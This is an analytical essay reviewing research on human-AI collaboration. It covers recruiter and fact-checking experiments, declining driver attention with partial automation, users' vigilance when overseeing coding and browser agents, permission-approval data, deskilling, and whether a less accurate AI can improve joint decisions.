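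Recruiters with the weaker AI improved from about 74.2% in the first half of the scored applications to 76.9% in the second. Those with the stronger AI went from 72.8% to 76.3%, and those with no AI from 70.9% to 73.8%. Dell'Acqua's summary of the study says that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved, but practice with the task itself seems enough to explain their improvement.

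### Collins's critique

Jason Collins raises three objections in his blog post *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). The first is that an employer who wanted accurate decisions should have removed the recruiters. They added almost nothing to the weaker AI's accuracy and lowered the stronger one's accuracy from 85% to 74%. If anything, Collins argues, they should have relied on the AI more. He adds that research comparing human judgement with statistical prediction commonly finds that a good algorithm makes people more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm alone.

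This is right about the task Dell'Acqua set. But employers usually keep a person involved because that person may know something the AI doesn't, and he says the conflict between AI quality and human effort matters most in such cases. A recruiter might notice that an applicant has written a CV to please the screening software, or know that a former employer's job titles mean little. The experiment gave recruiters almost no chance to use such knowledge. They saw only part of each candidate's information and used it to predict a test score, which is what the engineers had built the programs to do. The result is therefore weak evidence about work in which people can contribute knowledge of their own.

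An employer might also have to keep a person in charge, regardless of accuracy. Recruiters made the right decision 75.4% of the time with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The evidence for this difference is too weak to justify choosing the weaker AI, and it is much more certain that the stronger AI saves time. If the difference were real, each additional right decision would cost about $13 of a recruiter's time at the average hourly rate, which many employers would gladly pay.

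Collins's second objection is that the two groups read different words as well as different numbers. The group with the stronger AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that its makers were "very pleased". He suspects that people barely react to the difference between 75% and 85%, and that the wording changed their behaviour. If so, an employer could keep users of the better AI alert by describing it in the more cautious terms used for the weaker one, without making it any worse. He proposes repeating the experiment with different pairings of description and system.

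The experiment can't separate the effect of a better AI from the effect of praising it, and the remedy depends on which of the two reduced people's effort. The recruiters did practise with the AI, but in eight applications the weaker AI would make two mistakes on average and the stronger one 1.2. Few people could have told from practice which they had, so nearly all they knew about its quality came from the description. The design does resemble real workplaces, where companies tend to describe their better products in warmer terms.

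The third objection is statistical. Collins expects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, because he considers the treatment weak and the p-value is close to 0.05. He is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. The evidence on time is indeed much stronger, but the number of clicks gives little support for a difference in effort. Collins also couldn't check which measure of accuracy the registered plan had put first, because the plan was still under embargo. The order matters because one of the two main measures showed no difference and the other was borderline.

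### Publication and retellings

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) still cited the study as a working paper in March 2026, four years after its release. No direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest is a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), which also varied the quality of an AI adviser. People's final judgements generally became more accurate as the AI improved, but medium-quality and high-quality AI led to equally accurate judgements when people knew how good their AI was. The recruiters also knew how good their AI was, and their results are also compatible with equal accuracy.

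Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite the recruiter study to support the more modest claim that people can rely too much on an AI and overlook its limits. In their own experiment, they gave some of 758 management consultants access to GPT-4. On a task chosen because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with access were 19% less likely to reach the right answer. This is good evidence of misplaced reliance, but the experiment compared having an AI with not having one, so it can't show whether a less accurate AI would have been better.

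Popular accounts have overstated the results. Recruiters with high-quality AI were right slightly more often than recruiters with no AI, 74.4% of the time compared with 72.3%. But Ethan Mollick, who worked with Dell'Acqua on the consultant study, writes in the book *Co-Intelligence* that they made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". They also overruled the AI in a quarter of cases and improved about as much as everyone else, though Mollick writes that they followed it blindly and did not improve over time. Collins quotes the passage, which also appears on the website Big Think.

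*Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an article from Harvard Business School's AI institute, where Dell'Acqua is a researcher, calls the results "clear and striking." It reports that recruiters with the weaker AI outperformed those with the stronger one, but leaves out the size of the difference and its uncertainty. It also notes that Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend simply using worse AI, correcting a common misreading. He suggests stronger incentives for accuracy and "custom AI" that keeps people engaged, but he tested neither.

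Mollick's passage also describes recruiters becoming less skilled in their own judgement. The experiment could not detect this, because nobody who received an AI later worked without it.

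## Habit: how a long run of good results changes what users check

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment learned how accurate their AI was from a written description. Most people have to judge accuracy from experience, and each use without a problem makes the system seem more reliable. They then check less, or check only what is easy to see, such as whether a program runs. Because checking is how they find errors, they now find fewer, which makes the system seem even more reliable.

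Suppose an AI writes 100 reports a month, of which 5 are always wrong. In the first month, the user checks every report and finds all 5. After that, the user checks 10% of the reports for each error found the month before. A check always reveals an error, and nobody complains about the errors that get through. On average, this happens:

| Month | Reports checked | Errors found | Errors missed | AI's apparent accuracy |
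|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 97.5% |
| 3 | 25 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 98.8% |
| 4 | 13 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 99.4% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 99.8% |

The AI is as accurate in month 6 as in month 1, but the user wrongly counts unchecked reports as correct. In month 2, the user finds 2.5 errors in 50 checked reports. The error rate is still 5%, and a user who noticed this would keep checking half the reports.

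Checking also stops declining when the user learns of missed errors. If half of the missed errors lead to complaints, and the user counts those errors too, checking levels off at about a third of the reports. With a better AI that makes only one error a month, the user would check 10 reports in month 2 and one in month 3, but could miss at most one error a month.

In most of the incentive models, the worker knows the error rate and sensibly checks less when it falls. Here the user misjudges the error rate, and so can end up checking far less than the AI's accuracy justifies.

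### Partly automated cars

Some of the best evidence on how attention changes over weeks comes from studies of cars that steer and control their own speed on highways. The driver must still watch the road and take over when the system can't handle a situation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent Volvo S90s fitted with cameras to 29 commuters around Boston for four weeks each. Volvo's Pilot Assist system keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead.

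In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) measured the share of highway driving time that people spent using their eyes and hands for something else, such as a phone, food or grooming. They analysed the drivers in three groups because Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project.

| Drivers | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
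|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 (10 people) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| 2017–18 (10 people) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| 2018–19 (9 people) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, the drivers of 2016–17 and 2017–18 were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, as we would expect while they were still learning what it could do. In the last two weeks, they were more distracted with it. From the start, the drivers of 2018–19 were about twice as distracted with Pilot Assist as without it.

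The increases are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers of 2017–18 used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes, so 24.7% amounts to roughly nine minutes of distraction. Almost all of it was eating, grooming and similar activities, while their use of phones and car controls fell. The overall increase for these drivers is statistically significant, but the odds of distraction could plausibly have risen by anything from 20% to nearly sixteenfold. The increase for the 2016–17 drivers falls just short of significance.

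Heavier early use may explain the high starting level in 2018–19. Those drivers averaged two hours with Pilot Assist in their first two weeks, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for the earlier drivers, so they may have formed their habits before the second half of the trial began. But their training emphasised the system's benefits, while the earlier training had stressed its limitations. They also had the newest software, though the lead researcher, Ian Reagan, says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that he can't be sure it caused the differences.

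The project's most quoted figures come from the 2016–17 drivers alone. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally reported that, after a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. IIHS later found mistakes in the video coding and changed these figures to 3 and 17 times.

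The correction describes the 17-fold figure as a comparison with the beginning of the study. In the 2024 analysis, however, the odds of having both hands off the wheel were 17 times as high as in manual driving during the same two weeks, and about 10 times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. The share of time with both hands off rose from 0.5% to 6.2%. The next ten drivers, in 2017–18, almost never took both hands off, so the result did not replicate.

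### Learning the alarm's timing

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people through their first month with Tesla's Autopilot, a similar system. When the car detects no steering force, it first shows a silent reminder on the screen. If the driver doesn't respond, it adds sounds, then slows down and disables Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Between the first week and the fourth, silent reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while reminders that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. In the seconds around the silent reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. They also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things.

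Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do something else before the more unpleasant warnings began. The count of escalated warnings alone would therefore make it look as if these drivers had become more attentive. A silent reminder doesn't prove inattention either, because in about half the cases the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it. Drivers also differed greatly, and one accounted for 12 of the 16 times a car disabled Autopilot.

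### The cost of taking over late

A driver who looks away for a few seconds usually has time to correct a car that is drifting slowly towards the edge of its lane, but not to respond to a sudden failure. The Volvo drivers averaged 62 miles an hour, or 28 metres a second. Suppose that at this speed the automation fails to react to a stationary car 100 metres ahead. On a dry road, a driver who brakes hard after 1.5 seconds (slowing by 7 metres per second every second) stops about 3 metres short of it. A driver who brakes one second later hits it at about 41 miles an hour.

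Tesla's silent reminders lasted three seconds on average. In the first two weeks, the Volvo drivers studied in 2018–19 were distracted for an average of 19 seconds at a time while using Pilot Assist. A car going 100 km/h travels more than half a kilometre in that time.

These studies measured distraction, but not how many of the system's failures drivers caught, so they can't show whether more failures ended in harm. According to IIHS, driver disengagement was a major factor in every fatal crash involving partial automation whose investigation it had seen. Those investigations can't give a crash rate, because they don't cover trips on which a distracted driver got home safely. IIHS also reported in 2020 that automatic speed and distance control may improve safety, but that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a similar benefit from adding automatic steering. If that still holds,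 adding automatic steering has changed what drivers do without clearly making them safer.

### Assistants and agents

Waiting an hour to check an AI-written report usually does no harm, as long as nobody acts on it before then. But a finished report often looks right, so nothing prompts the reader to look for an error.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 students and professionals who regularly used generative AI. One checked the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another rarely looked at what a coding agent had done unless the result didn't work. A third started checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

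People had fewer occasions to think about the work when they used agents, which carry out many steps on their own. One participant said that earlier chatbots had required copying, pasting and going back and forth, but a coding agent could finish the job after a single request. Another watched YouTube while the agent worked.

Some of these people reasonably checked less when a task mattered little and more when a mistake would be serious. Others realised only afterwards that they had not been paying attention. Interviews probably miss the worst lapses, because people cannot report errors they never noticed.

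In the same paper, Dissanayake and colleagues report an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the check but contained a hidden defect, such as ignoring refunds when adding up a customer's charges. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

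Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of these they ran only checks that weren't specific to the task, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. They sometimes failed to recognise the defect even when a test exposed it. In four-fifths of the cases where they left a defect in place, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

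Most of the misses therefore came from people who had checked something. The agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, so the misses were not the result of a long run of success. Apparently, people can skip a closer look once a check passes, even when they have good reason to be suspicious.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with an agent that operates a web browser. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a technology company ran several tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or break down, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one of them, the participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to a food order, but only two were in the basket.

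Participants complained that the agent's step-by-step records were long and repetitive, so the researchers tried shorter displays with 12 people and tested a new design with another 12. The new design helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy. People who missed an error were more confident than they had been with the old design. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. With so few people, the studies could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy.

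Participants in the first study had never used this agent, so they can't have grown used to its successes. Their mistakes show that a plausible record can convince a newcomer. Someone who has seen the agent succeed for months has even less reason to open the browser and count the items.

### A survey of office workers

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University looked at a wider range of work. They collected 936 examples of generative AI use from 319 people who used it at work at least once a week. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. They were less likely to say so when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they had more confidence in their own ability.

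This is what we would expect if good results made people check less, but Lee and colleagues surveyed each person only once and don't claim that confidence was the cause. People may have more confidence in an AI when the task is simple, and simple tasks need less thought. They also didn't record whether the AI's answers were right, so they can't distinguish complacency from justified reliance.

Lee and colleagues also noticed that in their self-reports, participants sometimes confused putting less effort into using the AI with thinking less critically, especially when they liked the answer. Many participants said they spent less time gathering information and more time verifying it, so a fall in total effort could hide an increase in checking. The sample was also young and comfortable with technology.

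When participants in the coding experiment reported checking a task more thoroughly than usual, they had generally spent longer on it and run more tests. But participants who rated themselves higher overall were not reliably more thorough than others. Self-reports may therefore be more useful for tracking changes in one person's vigilance than for comparing different people.

### Approvals and interruptions

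Companies that run AI agents can see what users do instead of asking them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asked for permission before each action when the data were collected. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off these requests entirely in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

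Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with beginners approving each step and experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something needs correcting. If so, the drop in approvals overstates the decline in oversight, because a person who reads the agent's output as it works may catch more than someone who approves every step.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. A user who approves each step can refuse the next one and has little need to interrupt, so the change of settings alone would cause some increase in interruptions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. The data don't show how many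 errors users missed under either kind of supervision.

From August to December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from stepping in 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while the AI agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. The 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and users should accept them. The rejections may not mean that users had found mistakes, because people also reject plans when they want something different. But the rejections suggest that people who barely read routine requests still pay attention when they have a real choice to make.

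Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more requests.

This is close to a direct measurement of how a run of safe requests affects the catch rate, but it has several weaknesses. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose. People who approve quickly also get through more requests, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Tiredness would produce the same decline within a session, as the vigilance experiments showed. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most approvals with an automatic check that it sells as part of the product. Still, the low catch rate early in a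 session is hard to attribute to habit or tiredness and suggests that many people never read the requests closely.

Users can also turn a habit into a permanent setting. By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" after a hundred safe commands won't be asked before a dangerous one runs.

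### What people do after seeing an error

If good results reduce checking, a visible error should increase it. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that renewed attention may fade after a single success.

The evidence for this is thin. Only six people had a correct task in between, and the hidden defects ranged from very easy to very hard. The 9% is also suspiciously low. Participants fixed 39% of hidden defects that came before a visible failure in the same round, so if the failure's effect had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. The much lower rate suggests that chance, or something else about those six people and their tasks, contributed.

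Learning about missed errors may have a more lasting effect. Halfway through the experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks, and some discovered defects they had overlooked. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before seeing these results and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised defects more often. Everyone saw their results, so there was no comparison group, and practice could explain part of the improvement.

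People are also less willing to use an AI when they have seen it make more errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 US adults watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and saw it get one, three or five of them wrong. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

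These are small reactions to very different records. A person who expected the AI to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25, depending on the record. Participants had to write their own instructions for the AI, and doubts about doing this well may explain why bids were low even after one error. But the average bid was only about 6 cents lower after five errors than after one, when the difference in the AI's record would have justified a 20-cent drop. No group saw a perfect record, so the experiment can't show how a first error affects bids.

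The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complicated ones. Average bids were $0.23 with errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 with errors on complicated ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But in a questionnaire, people's expectations of AI fell more after seeing errors on simple diagrams. Two earlier studies described in the paper, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, also found that people judged an AI less accurate when it failed at something easy.

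In those studies, people seem to have judged the AI partly by what a person would find hard. We would normally be right to doubt an accountant who couldn't add. But an AI can fail at simple tasks and succeed at difficult ones, so a mistake on an easy task may be a poor guide to how it will do on harder ones. The opposite inference is more dangerous, because a user who has watched an AI solve a hard problem may assume that the simple steps don't need checking.

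After seeing an error, one person might stop using the AI for that kind of work, while another keeps using it and reads every answer. The bids reflect only the first reaction, but reading every answer is what raises the catch rate.

### Loss of skill

Finding errors takes knowledge as well as effort. In the coding experiment, people who called themselves beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant. Beginners were not correspondingly less confident. If people lose skill because an AI does their work, they can catch fewer errors even when they try just as hard.

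Bainbridge made this argument about plant operators in 1983, and one of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said much the same about programming. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested a short-term version of it in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that already had the answers. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone from the start.

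The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a person with the chatbot could pass that test without knowing any maths. They excluded about a quarter of the people working alone and only 3% of those with the chatbot. In a second experiment, they selected people using a test taken before anyone used the chatbot. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipped problems was no longer significant.

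How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked it for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or explanations. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in motivation.

These experiments lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to lose the ability to add fractions. The people working alone had just practised on a dozen problems, while those with AI help had practised less and then lost that help unexpectedly. Pay didn't depend on right answers. The results are good evidence that AI help can displace useful practice, but they don't show how fast an established professional skill fades. The experiments also measured how well people solve problems, which is a related but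 different skill from spotting mistakes in a finished answer.

A 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced an AI that helps find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterward.

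Loss of skill would explain the drop, but so might other changes. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, and Liu and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational. After AI was introduced, the patients examined without it may have been different, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully, a change of habit they could perhaps reverse quickly. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to keep working without AI for several months while others use it, then compare the two groups on similar patients.

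If the loss is real, its effect on the joint result depends on how much the AI still misses. Suppose an AI misses 10% of adenomas and the doctor finds half of those, so together they miss 5%. If the doctor's share then falls by a fifth, from 50% to 40%, they miss 6%. The AI would have to cut its misses from 10% to about 8.3% to make up for the doctor's lost skill.

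## Can a less accurate AI give better joint results?

If people check a more accurate AI less, an employer might get better results with a less accurate one. The strong form of this idea is to make an AI less accurate on purpose, or hide part of its output, to keep people alert, as with the "unreliable" AI in the model by Athey and colleagues. The weak form is that, once an AI is good enough, people's lower effort cancels part of each further gain in accuracy. Even if that is true, the most accurate AI could still give the best joint result.

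### What the strong claim requires

Suppose an employer can choose between an AI that errs in 10% of cases and one that errs in 15%. If the better AI is allowed to work alone, the worse one is worth choosing only if people checking its answers can bring the joint error below 10%. By the joint error formula, they must catch just over a third of its errors if they never overturn a right answer. If they overturn 5% of its right answers, they must catch 62% of its errors, and if they overturn 10%, they must catch more than 90%. If they overturn 12%, the joint error stays above 10% even if they catch every error.

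People therefore need to know, or be able to find out, things the AI doesn't know, and they must rarely overturn its right answers. They must also put in much more effort when the AI is less accurate. If they caught 40% of the better AI's errors and never overturned a right answer, the joint error rate would be 6%. To beat that with the worse AI, they would have to catch more than 60% of its errors.

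The claim that a less accurate AI can give better joint results is easiest to defend when a law or company policy forbids the AI from deciding alone. People using the less accurate AI then only have to outperform people using the more accurate one, who may do worse than that AI would alone.

### Why hiding information might help

Agarwal and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people do better when they see less of the information an AI can give them. Their participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates so that about 70% of the statements rated 0.7 were true.

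They define V(x) as the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing an assessment of x. An AI that decides alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

Suppose the AI rates half of a batch of statements at 0.5 and the other half at 0.9. If people see the ratings, their accuracy is the average of V(0.5) and V(0.9). If the designer hides the individual ratings, people know only that the average is 0.7, and their accuracy is V(0.7).

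V is convex if a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve. Then V(0.7) can't be higher than the average of V(0.5) and V(0.9), so hiding the ratings can't help. The same reasoning applies to every other way of blurring the assessments, including using a worse AI whose assessments are a blurred version of the better one's.

Hiding the ratings could help if high-confidence ratings made people careless enough. If V were 80% at 0.5, 85% at 0.7 and 86% at 0.9, people would be right 83% of the time with the ratings and 85% without them. A fall in effort therefore isn't enough to show whether the strong claim is true, because that depends on the shape of V.

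This reasoning assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. It would fail if the wording mattered, or if people and the AI relied heavily on the same evidence.

### The fact-checking experiment

In the first stage, 1,501 US adults each checked 30 statements. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for each right answer, and learned after each statement whether it was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided.

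Yet V was approximately convex, and a statistical test gave no reason to doubt it (p = 0.96). These are some of the estimates:

| AI's assessment that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People shown the assessment are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

If a batch contained equal numbers of statements rated 0.24 and 0.81, people who saw the ratings would be right 76% of the time, while people who knew only the average rating would be right about 63% of the time. The second group would probably work harder, but not nearly hard enough to make up for the missing information.

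People did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. This suggests selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the uncertain ones. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that people should judge the statements rated between 0.33 and 0.69 and the AI should judge the rest.

In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tried five arrangements, with eight statements in each:

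| Arrangement | Estimate from stage 1 | Result in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People shown every assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People shown one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% | – |
| Selective automation, assessments hidden | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Selective automation, assessments shown | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. People without AI did better than expected, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also somewhat easier for people. The AI's assessments therefore helped less than predicted, but they still raised accuracy by 3.5 points.

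They did so even though people put in less effort. With the assessments, people used outside sources for 63.0% of statements instead of 69.4%, clicked the search link for 37.2% instead of 41.8%, and spent 44.6 seconds per statement instead of 48.3. Agarwal and colleagues call these drops of 9% to 11%, though the drop in time is closer to 8%.

They also estimated how much this loss of effort damaged people's own judgement. Across all statements, it lowered the probability that a person's own information pointed to the right answer by only 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. For statements that the AI rated as probably false, the drop was 2.7 points.

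Correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI's information. These participants mostly needed to stop overruling good advice, which a less accurate AI would not have taught them to do.

Selective automation also saved time. With the assessments shown, people spent an average of 20 seconds per statement, counting the automated ones as zero. This was less than half the time they spent when they decided everything. Hiding the assessments cut the average to 16 seconds and barely affected accuracy. Direct collaboration between people and the AI thus added almost nothing once the work was divided well. Even a statistical formula that combined people's stated probabilities with the AI's assessments would have been right only 75.3% of the time.

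The drawback is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. If it gives each of 100 statements a 0.95 probability of being true, about five false ones will pass as true. The experiment counted all errors equally, and a designer who was more worried about some errors than others would give people different cases to check.

The experiment also provides little evidence about habit. Each person checked a few dozen statements, saw a probability for each one, and immediately learned whether they were right. Someone who has used an excellent AI for a year without such feedback might respond quite differently to a rating of 0.95.

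### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol

If V stays the same when the AI changes, it can be used to predict how people would do with a better one. Agarwal and colleagues made this calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements:

| | GPT-4o | Sol without web search | Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 80.4% | 86.4% |
| People shown every assessment | 74.1% | 78.3% | 83.0% |
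| Selective automation | 75.7% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 14.2% | 13.9% |

With web search, Sol is 13.1 points more accurate than GPT-4o, but people are only 8.9 points more accurate when they see Sol's assessments than when they see GPT-4o's. They lose about a third of the improvement, much as the weak claim predicts, though probably more through overconfidence than through lower effort. Because they still do much better with Sol, the strong claim fails here even when the AI is not allowed to decide alone.

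No participants worked with Sol, so these are predictions. If its record made people more careless, their accuracy would be lower than 83.0%. But it would have to fall by almost nine more points before they did better with GPT-4o.

Under selective automation, people would still make the decision on roughly one statement in seven, but they would hardly improve the result. Most of those statements have ratings near 0.33 or 0.69, where people are only slightly more accurate than the AI. The gain over leaving everything to the AI falls from 2.3 points with GPT-4o to 0.4 with Sol.

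Even that gain is uncertain. The researchers examined 20 of the cases in which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12. Sol's real error rate may therefore be far below 13.6%, and some of the statements left to people may have no clear answer.

### A loan experiment in which less information helped

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found that people can do better when they see less of an AI's output. They asked 149 US loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to judge real applications from borrowers who had either repaid on time or failed to. Each specialist judged ten applications under each of five conditions and earned a bonus for every right decision.

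| What the specialists saw besides the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's estimated probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 70% | 66.6% |

The yes/no signal at 50% beat the full probability by 4 points, or by 2.9 after adjusting for differences between the applications. Approving every loan would have been right 66% of the time.

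The specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. Someone with doubts about an applicant might deny the loan if the AI estimates a 55% chance of repayment, but approve it if told only that the chance is above 50%, because that range also includes much safer applicants. Grouping weak recommendations with strong ones makes people more likely to follow the weak ones.

This is good evidence for simplifying an AI's output, but not for making the AI less accurate. Users can still tell from the 50% signal which outcome is more likely, whereas a less accurate AI would put some applicants on the wrong side of the 50% threshold. Signals at 30% and 70% did no better than the full probability, so hiding information did not help by itself.

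The specialists also didn't try harder when they were given less information. They spent 42.6 seconds on each application with the yes/no signal at 50%, about 7% less than with the full probability. The strong claim predicts more effort, so something else must have caused this improvement.

The specialists also had no useful information that the AI lacked. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, about 8 points more often than specialists with the best signal. Dreyfuss and Hoong wanted a solution for lenders that must keep a person in charge, for example because they may need to defend a decision against a claim of discrimination.

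In the fact-checking experiment, a simplified three-level signal did no better than the full probability. Agarwal and colleagues explain the difference by noting that their participants could add their own information. They calculate that a yes/no signal would also have made the fact-checkers agree with the AI most often, but more agreement doesn't always improve results when people sometimes know more than the AI.

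A designer could instead exaggerate the AI's confidence to stop people overruling it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this would have raised the fact-checkers' accuracy from the 73.5% they achieved with honest ratings to 74.7%, if they had believed the exaggerated ratings. Once the fact-checkers learned to discount those ratings, their accuracy would have fallen to 73.3%.

### Radiologists and shared evidence

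In 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and two colleagues reported an experiment with professional radiologists that also gives some support to hiding an AI's output. According to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but access to it did not change their average performance. For some cases, withholding it made them more accurate.

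The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its opinion as independent of their own, though both often relied on the same evidence. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease beforehand, and a shadow on the X-ray leads both the radiologist and the AI to raise that to 70%. The combined probability is still 70%, because both relied on the same shadow. If they had relied on separate evidence, it would be about 84%.

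This double-counting was most harmful when the AI was uncertain. The strong claim is about a different problem, in which confident advice makes people stop looking. Hiding only the uncertain assessments might help these radiologists, but they would still see all the confident advice.

Moehring argues that a slightly weaker AI could sometimes help more if it used information the radiologist didn't already have. If such an AI put the probability at 65%, a radiologist whose own estimate was 70% could properly combine the two into about 81%. The improvement would come from the new evidence, despite the lower accuracy, so an employer couldn't get the same benefit by adding random mistakes to the original AI.

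Medical diagnosis offers some evidence that differences between human and AI errors matter. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone because the two made systematically different errors.

### How bad an aid can be

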